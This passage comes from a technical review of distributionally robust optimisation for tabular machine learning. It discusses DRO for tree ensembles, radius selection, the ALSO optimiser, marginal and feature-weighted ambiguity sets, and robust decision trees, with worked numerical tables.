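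As in WhyShift, it is unclear whether the trees' advantage comes from robustness or just a better fit to the source. Namkoong says model class has a first-order impact on robustness, but the regression explains performance on the target, and source accuracy is not among the factors he lists. Adding it would show how much of the trees' lead remains when two models are equally accurate in California.

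### How to fit DRO to a tree ensemble

Boosted trees can use a DRO objective with a fairly small change. In ordinary boosting, each new tree tries to correct the errors of the trees before it. The algorithm computes a gradient for every row (how fast that row's loss changes with its prediction) and fits the next tree to these gradients. A DRO version adds a reweighting step to each round:

1. Compute the current ensemble's loss on every row.
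2. Find the worst-case multipliers for these losses within the ambiguity set.
3. Multiply each row's gradient by its multiplier.
4. Fit the next tree to the multiplied gradients, add it to the ensemble and repeat.

Step 3 gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss wherever the worst-case multipliers are unique. The multipliers already maximise the loss, so a very small change in them has no first-order effect.

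For the four rows from the first section, the table shows the size of the log-loss gradient with respect to each row's predicted log-odds, assuming the outcome occurred in every row.

| Loss on the row | ERM | Chi-squared, r = 0.1125 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 1.3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.45 |

The last row already supplies 55% of the total gradient under ERM, and its share rises to 73% with the chi-squared set and 69% with CVaR. CVaR also removes the first two rows from the round. At α = 0.1, each tree would learn from only 2,000 of 20,000 Californians, and that subset would partly change from one tree to the next.

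The result is still an approximation. An algorithm that builds trees one split at a time does not find the best possible ensemble even for the ordinary loss. XGBoost also uses the curvature of the loss to decide how far to move each prediction, and DRO changes that curvature. Raising a row's loss raises its multiplier as well, which makes the worst-case loss curve upwards more steeply. For a KL opponent with weights proportional to exp(loss/γ), the curvature for one row in a large table is approximately

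$$w\left(\ell''+\frac{(\ell')^2}{\gamma}\right),$$

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the row's loss. A simple implementation that only multiplies the ordinary curvature by w leaves out the second term. For a row with a loss of 1.3 and γ = 1, it understates the curvature by a factor of nearly four, so the algorithm takes too large a step on exactly the rows that DRO emphasises. A lower learning rate can compensate, but that adds to the tuning.

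The dro library makes such models available to ordinary users. It supports 79 of the 126 possible pairings of 14 DRO formulations with 9 model types. Liu and colleagues fit linear and kernel models nearly exactly, but neural networks and tree ensembles only approximately.

The current release has KL, chi-squared and CVaR versions of both LightGBM and XGBoost, which Liu and colleagues describe as "solved by function approximation". It offers group DRO for linear models and neural networks but not for trees. It also lists no Wasserstein version for trees. That is harder to build because the usual algorithms follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and a tree's predictions stay constant until a feature crosses a threshold. Users can compute the worst-case distribution only for linear models, so they have no ready-made way to check what a robust XGBoost model protects against.

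In their library, Liu and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½ used in the first section, so covering every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population takes a radius of 9 rather than 4.5. Copying a radius from one paper into another program could easily make the set half or twice the intended size.

Speed also affects how well anyone can tune DRO. On 10,000 rows, a standard implementation of marginal (feature-only) DRO took more than two hours for one fit, while the library takes 2.7 seconds. Trying 200 configurations would take over 400 hours with the standard implementation and about nine minutes with the library. Part of the speedup comes from solving a simpler problem, because the library's version compares each row only with its nearest neighbours, while the original method compares all pairs of rows.

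Liu and colleagues report running times for these methods but no accuracies. Apart from the regression, the clearest test of worst-case weights on trees is the KL experiment described earlier, which had mixed results. Comparing robust and ordinary XGBoost on many targets, with the same tuning budget, would address the confound most directly.

### Choosing the radius without target data

The radius is DRO's most important setting, and ordinary validation is a poor way to choose it. With unlimited data, ERM has the lowest average source loss of any model in its class, so a positive radius can only match it or do worse. A modeller who tunes on average source performance will therefore choose a DRO model only if it happens to reduce overfitting or the validation sample happens to favour it.

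Chance can easily determine which of two similar models scores higher in validation. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of 4,000 validation records. The difference in their measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 0.35 points. A DRO model that is truly a third of a point less accurate on the source would still score higher roughly one time in six.

The two-group population from the section on pessimism shows how much the choice of radius depends on the validation rule. The outcome occurs for 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Of the three candidate models, ERM predicts those rates, CVaR training at α = 0.8 predicts 67% and 60%, and CVaR training at α = 0.5 predicts 50% for everyone. The table gives each model's log loss under six validation rules, with the lowest in bold.

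| Validation rule | ERM | CVaR, α = 0.8 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the source | **0.587** | 0.609 | 0.693 |
| Average loss in the worse-served group | **0.673** | **0.673** | 0.693 |
| CVaR at 0.8 on the source | 0.678 | **0.659** | 0.693 |
| CVaR at 0.5 on the source | 0.893 | 0.791 | **0.693** |
| Average loss on a target where B's rate falls to 40% | **0.627** | 0.649 | 0.693 |
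| Average loss on a target where A's rate falls to 60% | 0.725 | **0.678** | 0.693 |

Validating on average source loss selects ERM. Worst-group validation cannot distinguish ERM from the milder DRO model, because they make the same predictions for group B. Validating on CVaR selects the model trained at the CVaR level used for validation, so the modeller still has to decide how large a shift to guard against.

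Validation on the target does show which model is best, but the best model depends on the target. ERM is best if group B's rate falls, and the milder DRO model is best if group A's rate falls. The model trained on the CVaR set at α = 0.5 is best for neither target, even though both lie in that set.

In WhyShift's Puerto Rican results, too, validating on target records helped and validating on Californian subgroups did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that a little validation data from the target "goes a long way". The amount needed depends on how much the candidate configurations differ in accuracy. If a model is right 75% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 100 target records has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for 4,000 records. With only 100 records, chance would heavily influence which of 200 configurations was chosen.

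DRO is attractive because it needs no data from the target distribution. If labelled target data are available, ERM can use them too, either to choose its settings or as extra training rows. So when DRO is tuned on target data, a gain over ERM counts in its favour only if ERM gets the same records and the same number of tuning trials.

One of Namkoong's main conclusions is that the validation method matters a lot. This part of the view is well supported, and it partly explains why DRO looks so erratic. Two teams could use the same ambiguity set and data, validate differently, and report opposite results.

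### ALSO, an optimiser that beats ordinary training

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* that DRO can beat ERM when both train the same network with the same tuning budget, which is evidence against the view that the objective has little effect. They argue that outdated optimisers have limited DRO's performance. Practitioners usually train networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, but most general DRO methods take plain gradient steps or use techniques that work poorly on neural networks.

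Their algorithm, ALSO (Adaptive Loss Scaling Optimizer), uses Adam for the network and learns the weights π on the training rows at the same time. For tables, where every row has its own weight, the objective is essentially

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{equal weights}),$$

plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. The number λ takes the place of a radius, and a larger λ keeps the weights closer to equal. ALSO changes the weights gradually, because a high loss early in training may only mean that the network has not yet learned the row. It also extrapolates. Each step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is meant to stop the network and the weights from chasing each other in circles.

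Feoktistov and colleagues tested ALSO on 14 tabular datasets with between 6,400 and 723,412 training rows, many with a shift between training and test data, rare outcomes or extreme values. The model was always MLP-PLR, an MLP with a special encoding of numerical features. Each method usually got 100 tuning trials, followed by 15 runs with different random seeds. The baseline minimised the average loss with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The table shows on how many datasets each DRO method had a better or worse mean score than AdamW.

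| Method | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALSO | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| FastDRO | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Spectral Risk | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| RECOVER | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| DRAGO | 1 | 0 | 13 |

ALSO's wins on all 14 datasets are unlikely to be luck, but most of the gains are tiny. On six of the eight regression tasks, ALSO reduced the error by less than 0.5%. On four of the six classification tasks, it raised AUC by about 0.001 or less. The larger gains were on Weather and California Housing (error down by 1.8% and 2.3%) and on Ecom Offers and Churn (AUC up by 0.017 and 0.005).

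RECOVER, an older method, uses the same kind of KL penalty as ALSO, but it computes the worst-case weights exactly at each step instead of learning them gradually. RECOVER beat AdamW on one dataset, and ALSO beat RECOVER on all 14. Since the model was the same and the ambiguity set nearly the same, the training procedure determined whether DRO looked better or worse than ERM. The study therefore counts against the claim that DRO cannot beat ordinary training on the same network, but it supports the broader claim that the choice of ambiguity set is not the most important factor.

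It is less certain that the worst-case weights produce ALSO's gains. Feoktistov and colleagues ran two further checks. They trained with plain Adam at ALSO's settings, which is what ALSO becomes if the weights are equal and it does not extrapolate. They also tuned a version of ALSO that learns the weights but does not extrapolate. These are the results on the four datasets with the largest gains:

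| Dataset | AdamW | Adam, ALSO's settings | ALSO without extrapolation | ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (error) | 1.5208 | 1.5199 | 1.5209 | 1.4928 |
| California Housing (error) | 0.4602 | 0.4554 | 0.4533 | 0.4495 |
| Ecom Offers (AUC) | 0.5810 | 0.5972 | 0.5975 | 0.5976 |
| Churn (AUC) | 0.8616 | 0.8620 | 0.8597 | 0.8666 |

On Ecom Offers, plain Adam recovers almost all of ALSO's gain without any reweighting, probably because Adam and AdamW apply the penalty on parameter size differently. On Weather and Churn, the gain disappears when ALSO stops extrapolating, even though it still learns worst-case weights. Reweighting alone seems to help only on California Housing, where the improvement over Adam (0.0021) is smaller than the variation between runs. Feoktistov and colleagues' conclusion that hyperparameters do not explain ALSO's lead over Adam holds for Weather but not for Ecom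 Offers or Black Friday. On Black Friday, Adam ties with ALSO when it uses ALSO's settings.

The tuning range includes settings that keep ALSO close to ERM. At the lowest learning rate for the weights, after 50 passes through the Adult data, a row with a loss of 1.3 would have only about 5% more weight than a row with a loss of 0.3. Since the tuning uses average validation performance, it may well favour such settings.

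The final scores are also averages over the test data. The study reports no worst-group results on tables. It includes no tree ensembles, so it cannot show whether ALSO would close the gap to XGBoost. Training the same network with extrapolated Adam steps and equal weights would show whether the gain on Weather requires DRO.

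## The view that a better-chosen ambiguity set makes the method work

Most of the evidence so far comes from generic ambiguity sets, such as all distributions within some chi-squared distance of the training data. DRO's defenders argue that these sets failed because nobody had designed them to resemble a real shift. Namkoong holds a version of this view despite his critical benchmarks. He wants researchers to base ambiguity sets on evidence of how populations differ, and he considers DRO useful when a real shift can be described briefly, as with fairness across demographic groups.

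### Early gains on digits, dogs and crime rates

Duchi and Namkoong reported gains on real data years before the tabular benchmarks. In their first experiment, they trained a digit classifier on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with up to 10% replaced by typewritten ones. The classifier was a linear model on features from a small neural network, and the training data did not mark which images were typewritten. The table shows error rates (%) on typewritten test digits for ERM and for chi-squared DRO with a radius of 50.

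| Typewritten share of training images | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 points. But it did not help everywhere, and when the training data included no typewritten images, errors on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4% under DRO.

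The pattern fits the defenders' argument fairly well. By the earlier formula for subgroups, a chi-squared radius of 50 covers every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of the data. When typewritten digits are 10% of the images, they lie well inside the ambiguity set, and DRO removes 71% of ERM's errors on them. DRO removes 14% both when they are 1% of the images, at the edge of the set, and when they are 0.1%, outside it. When there are none, it removes 3%.

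But digit images are unusually favourable data for a generic ambiguity set. A digit nearly always has one right label, so a high loss usually means the image is unusual. In a census table, many rows with high losses describe people whose outcome was unlikely given their features.

The second experiment used photographs of dogs from 120 breeds, with 100 training images per breed. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. DRO reached 17% accuracy on the hardest breed, compared with 3% for ERM, and 38% over all breeds, compared with 28%. Because the average improved too, Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO acted partly as regularisation here. That is plausible with 12,000 features and 12,000 training images.

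Only the third experiment used tabular data. The task was to predict violent crime rates in 2,118 American communities from 122 attributes. Duchi and Namkoong compared chi-squared DRO with lasso, ridge and elastic net, which are linear models with different penalties on their coefficients. Over 50 random splits, DRO's median error was similar to theirs or slightly higher, but its largest errors were much smaller. As the radius increased, the median error rose slowly and the maximum error fell.

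This is the trade-off DRO is meant to make, and it is evidence in DRO's favour on tabular data. But the test communities came from the same population as the training ones, so the experiment measures performance in the tail without any distribution shift. The competing models were also all linear. When Gardner later used a version of this table with high crime as a binary outcome, no DRO method had better worst-group accuracy than the tree ensembles.

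### Limiting what may change

A generic f-divergence set lets the opponent choose a separate multiplier for every row. A modeller can narrow the set by limiting what the multiplier depends on.

| The multiplier depends on | Shifts the opponent can imitate |
|---|---|
| The whole row, including the outcome | Any change in how common the recorded rows are |
| All the features | X-shift only |
| Chosen features, such as age | A new age mix, with everything else following age as before |
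| Chosen features and the outcome | A new relation between the outcome and those features |

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, developed the second kind under the name marginal DRO. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q_X}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_X}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid X\big]\Big],$$

where Q_X ranges over the feature distributions of all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the source. The inner expectation averages the loss over people with the same features, so luck in individual outcomes cancels out before the opponent moves. In the two-group example from the section on pessimism, this lowers ERM's worst-case loss at α = 0.5 from 0.893 to 0.673.

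Marginal DRO addresses the complaint that DRO fits noise. Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and ordinary DRO by fitting a line through the origin to data that no such line fits well. ERM greatly underestimates the loss in the worst subpopulation, and ordinary DRO overestimates it. Only marginal DRO picks a line that suits the data on both sides of zero.

The inner expectation is hard to estimate because few people in a wide table share all their features. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the features, which lets them pool similar people. At one setting of their method, the guaranteed error shrinks like n to the power −1/(d + 1), where n is the number of rows and d is the number of features that may shift. Halving this error takes about a thousand times as many rows when nine features may shift, compared with four times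 as many when only one may. So a modeller who knows that only age will shift gets a set that is less pessimistic and easier to estimate from a sample. However, Duchi and colleagues also see good results in high dimensions, and suspect that the guarantee is too conservative.

Duchi and colleagues report that marginal DRO did well on unseen subpopulations when predicting wine quality and reoffending. But under a pure X-shift, one sufficiently flexible model suits every feature mix, and with enough data ERM finds it, so marginal DRO has nothing to improve. Marginal DRO can therefore help when the model is too simple for the data, like the line through the origin, or when rows are scarce. It can improve less on a well-tuned tree ensemble, which may be why it did no better than the trees in Gardner's comparison.

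Marginal DRO also assumes that outcomes depend on the features in the same way everywhere, but changes in that relationship (Y|X-shift) account for most of the large drops in performance between states. Duchi and colleagues accept that this assumption can be too optimistic. In predicting reoffending, for example, unrecorded income or location may affect the outcome and differ between groups. They extend the method to allow for such hidden causes, but the resulting bound on the loss gets looser as their effect grows.

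### Two case studies in choosing the variables

Namkoong's talk includes two case studies of restricted sets, both with support vector machines. In the first, the models predicted income, with people under 25 as the source and everyone older as the target. The researchers divided people into age groups, mostly five years wide, and ranked the features by how much their distributions differed between groups. They let the opponent change only the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, using both marginal and Wasserstein DRO. Accuracy in the worst age group varied a lot with the number of features the opponent could change.

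The second case study concerned public health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, one of the pairs on which DRO did poorly in WhyShift. The opponent could change the relation between the outcome and a chosen subset of features. The relation between insurance and income differed most between the two states. Performance again depended heavily on the features chosen.

These results qualify the earlier finding that model class matters far more than the ambiguity set. The regression over 10,000 DRO models compared distances and radii but not choices of which variables may shift, so those choices could still have a large effect.

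However, both rankings used information about the target. The first used the features of people over 25. The second needed insurance records from Louisiana, because measuring a change in the relation between insurance and income requires outcomes from both states. High sensitivity to the choice of variables is also a risk for a modeller without such data, who could easily pick the wrong ones.

### A separate cost of change for each feature

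In *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025) try to design an ambiguity set without target data. They criticise a 2024 method by Liu and co-authors, which also prioritises the features that shift most, for requiring target data and treating each feature as either fixed or free to change. Their own method sets a separate penalty for changing each feature.

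Their example is a survey used to predict homelessness. If the agency rewords a question or moves the interviews somewhere else, people may answer differently although their housing situation is the same. Some answers are more fragile than others. Sun and colleagues therefore use a Wasserstein set with the distance

$$d = \sum_j \gamma_j\,|x_j-x'_j| \;+\; \sum_k \delta_k\,\mathbf{1}[z_k\neq z'_k],$$

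where the x are numerical features and the z are categories. The opponent cannot change outcomes. The modeller sets the costs by stating how reliable each feature is. If a feature has C categories and a record keeps its category with probability ρ, then δ = log(ρ(C − 1)/(1 − ρ)). If a numerical feature moves by at most u with probability ρ, then γ = −log(1 − ρ)/u. The radius is −log θ, where a θ near 1 gives almost no robustness.

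The table shows this calculation for three invented features at θ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.69. The last column assumes the opponent uses the whole budget on that feature.

| Feature | Assumption | Cost of a change | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, 4 categories | 90% of records keep their category | 3.30 | Changing 21% of records |
| Housing type, 4 categories | 60% of records keep their category | 1.50 | Changing 46% of records |
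| Weekly hours | 80% of changes are within 4 hours | 0.40 per hour | Moving every record by 1.7 hours |

When all features are numerical, a Wasserstein set penalises the coefficients by the radius times the largest value of |β_j|/γ_j, where β_j is the coefficient on feature j. A fragile feature has a small γ_j, so a large coefficient on it is penalised heavily. The design amounts to regularisation with a separate strength for each feature.

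Sun and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets with between 132 and 12,960 rows. They drew each feature's reliability at random, set its cost accordingly, and then used the same reliabilities to create 5,000 noisy copies of the test data. They compared the method with lasso logistic regression and an earlier Wasserstein method that gives every feature the same cost.

Compared with the earlier Wasserstein method, the new one reduced calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and actual rates, by up to 36% on average over the noisy copies and up to 42% on the worst copy. It raised AUC by up to 18% on average and up to 48% on the worst copy. These are the best cases over all datasets and settings, though the improvements were consistent over a wide range of radii. A very small radius gave little protection, and a very large one made results worse. With equal costs, the new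 algorithm took 21 seconds on a table of online shoppers, while the earlier one took over two hours.

The shifts in these tests are simulated from the assumptions that define the set, so the results show that the method works when those assumptions hold. Sun and colleagues also tested seven scenarios in which the actual reliabilities differed from the assumed ones by up to 0.2, and report that performance stayed strong. But the noise in those scenarios still had the assumed form and affected each feature independently. A real change of wording might shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

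The baselines were at a disadvantage too. Sun and colleagues chose the lasso penalty and the radius of the earlier method by cross-validation on clean data, which favours settings with little robustness. Only the new method used the reliabilities. The simulated shifts also leave the share of each outcome unchanged, unlike the shift from California to Puerto Rico.

### Decision trees that withstand changed answers

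The idea of pricing each feature by its reliability came from earlier work on trees. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, train a single small tree for data in which survey answers may change. For whole-number features, the opponent can add any changes ξ that satisfy

$$\sum_i\sum_f \gamma_{if}\,|\xi_{if}| \;\le\; \epsilon,$$

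where i runs over rows and f over features. If a value stays the same with probability ρ, changing it by one unit costs log(1/(1 − ρ)), which is 2.3 for a reliability of 90% and 0.9 for one of 60%. All the rows share one budget. Earlier robust trees let every row change by its worst amount at once, which Justin and colleagues consider too conservative.

For a given tree, the worst case is easy to compute:

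1. For each correctly classified row, find the cheapest change that sends it to a leaf with the wrong prediction.
2. Sort the rows by this cost.
3. Apply the changes from the cheapest upwards until the budget runs out.

Suppose a tree predicts a high income for anyone who works over 40 hours a week, and this is right for four people who work 41, 42, 44 and 55 hours. The tree becomes wrong about them if their recorded hours are lowered to 40. If each hour of change uses 0.5 of the budget, these changes use 0.5, 1, 2 and 7.5. A total budget of 2 covers the first two, so the tree loses two correct predictions in the worst case.

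Robust training therefore favours thresholds that few people fall close to and features whose values rarely change. It can do this even though the loss counts errors, because the proof that DRO and ERM pick the same classifier under such a loss applies to an opponent who reweights rows. If the opponent instead changes the values in the rows, two trees with equally many errors can have different worst cases. Finding the best tree is harder, because an optimisation program must propose a tree, compute its worst case, add that case as a constraint, and repeat until no new constraint rules the tree out.

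Justin and colleagues report that the robust tree improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85% over an ordinary optimal tree. These figures come from public datasets in scenarios "where the distribution shift is known", so the shifts are presumably simulated, as in the logistic regression study. They report similar gains when the modeller knows the reliabilities only imperfectly.

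A gain in average accuracy is notable because generic ambiguity sets usually reduce it. But an interpretable decision tree about three levels deep is a weak model for most tabular data, and outperforming another such tree does not show that the robust tree would outperform XGBoost under the same shift.

### How large the set should be

A well-shaped set still needs a radius. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 bounds came up in the first section, show how the best radius depends on the size of the shift. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between source and target. Their bound for DRO is

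$$\text{excess loss on the target}\;\le\; L\,\max(0,\,D-r)\;+\;\Lambda_r\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{sampling error}.$$

The excess loss is measured against the best model for the target. L is the most that any model's loss can change when a record moves by one unit. The first term is L times the part of the shift that the set does not cover. The penalty Λ_r is the most that the loss of the best model for the source can rise within radius r. J_S and J_T are the lowest possible losses in source and target, so no training method can affect their difference.

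Suppose that L = 1, D = 0.3 and Λ_r = 0.4r. The part of the bound that depends on the radius is then:

| Radius | Distance term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The best radius here equals the size of the shift. With a radius three times too large, the bound is worse than ERM's.

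The comparison with ERM favours DRO less than it appears to. With unlimited source data, ERM picks the best model for the source, if there is only one. By the definition of Λ, that model's loss can rise by at most Λ_D (0.12 in this example) on a target at distance D, so ERM satisfies the same bound as DRO with the ideal radius. The general bound for ERM is higher, at 0.30, only because it allows for the most sensitive model in the class. Li and colleagues give an example in which ERM's loss does rise by the full amount, but there DRO chooses the same model as ERM at every radius below 1. The bounds are therefore more useful for choosing the radius than for showing that DRO beats ERM.

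According to Li and colleagues, DRO suits problems where the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the radius can be set to that size. If the modeller knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, a related method called robust satisficing can have the better bound. The modeller sets an acceptable loss, and the method finds the model whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data.

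They tested these ideas on two inventory problems. In one, a seller decides how much of two products to stock before knowing the demand. In the other, a network of sites can order stock early, or later move it between sites and place emergency orders. Demand rises after training, by an amount the planner may misjudge. Robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO when early orders were cheap and the planner greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank and eventually reversed as early orders became more expensive and the planner overestimated the rise. The harmful direction is obvious in such problems, because running out of stock is costly. In a census table, it is much harder to say in advance which way incomes will differ among people with the same recorded features.

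### Why not correct for the shift directly?

A modeller who knows a shift well enough to choose a good ambiguity set for it may not need DRO. If they know the target's age mix, they can reweight the source data to match it. If they have labelled records from Louisiana, they can train on them. If they know the error rate in survey answers, they can add errors at that rate to the training data and run ERM on the result. Sun and colleagues did not include this last baseline, which minimises the average loss under exactly the noise they simulate.

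Defenders reply that an ambiguity set requires only a range of possible targets, whereas these corrections require a specific one. In the invented example of managers, 70% of those in California have a high income. Suppose a modeller expects the rate elsewhere to be between 40% and 60%. DRO over that range predicts 50%, which gives a log loss of 0.693 whatever the true rate is. ERM predicts the Californian rate of 70%, which gives a loss of 0.696 if the true rate is 60% and 0.865 if it is 40%. DRO therefore does at least as well as ERM across the whole range, even though the modeller knows the rate only roughly.

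But the modeller could have made the same prediction without DRO by replacing 70% with the middle of the range. The reply is more convincing when many features may change together and there is no obvious middle to choose, or when one model has to serve many targets. An agency that knows which questions it will reword, but not how the answers will change, is in roughly this position.

A simulation by Duchi and Namkoong supports this view. A hidden variable G between 0 and 1 changed how the outcome depended on the features, and low values of G were rare in the 1,000 training rows. Duchi and Namkoong used 100 extra records with G = 0.5 to choose the divergence and radius. The resulting model did well at G = 0, which never occurred in training, and lost little on average. The extra records came from a population only halfway to G = 0, but they were labelled, so ERM could have used them too.

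Named groups are the best-tested kind of partial knowledge on real tables. Group DRO can use them without knowing their proportions in the target data. Experiments by Kim and colleagues only partly support the view that a better-chosen ambiguity set makes the method work. Group DRO with true labels helped the worst-served groups a great deal, but so did simply balancing TabICL's context across the same groups.
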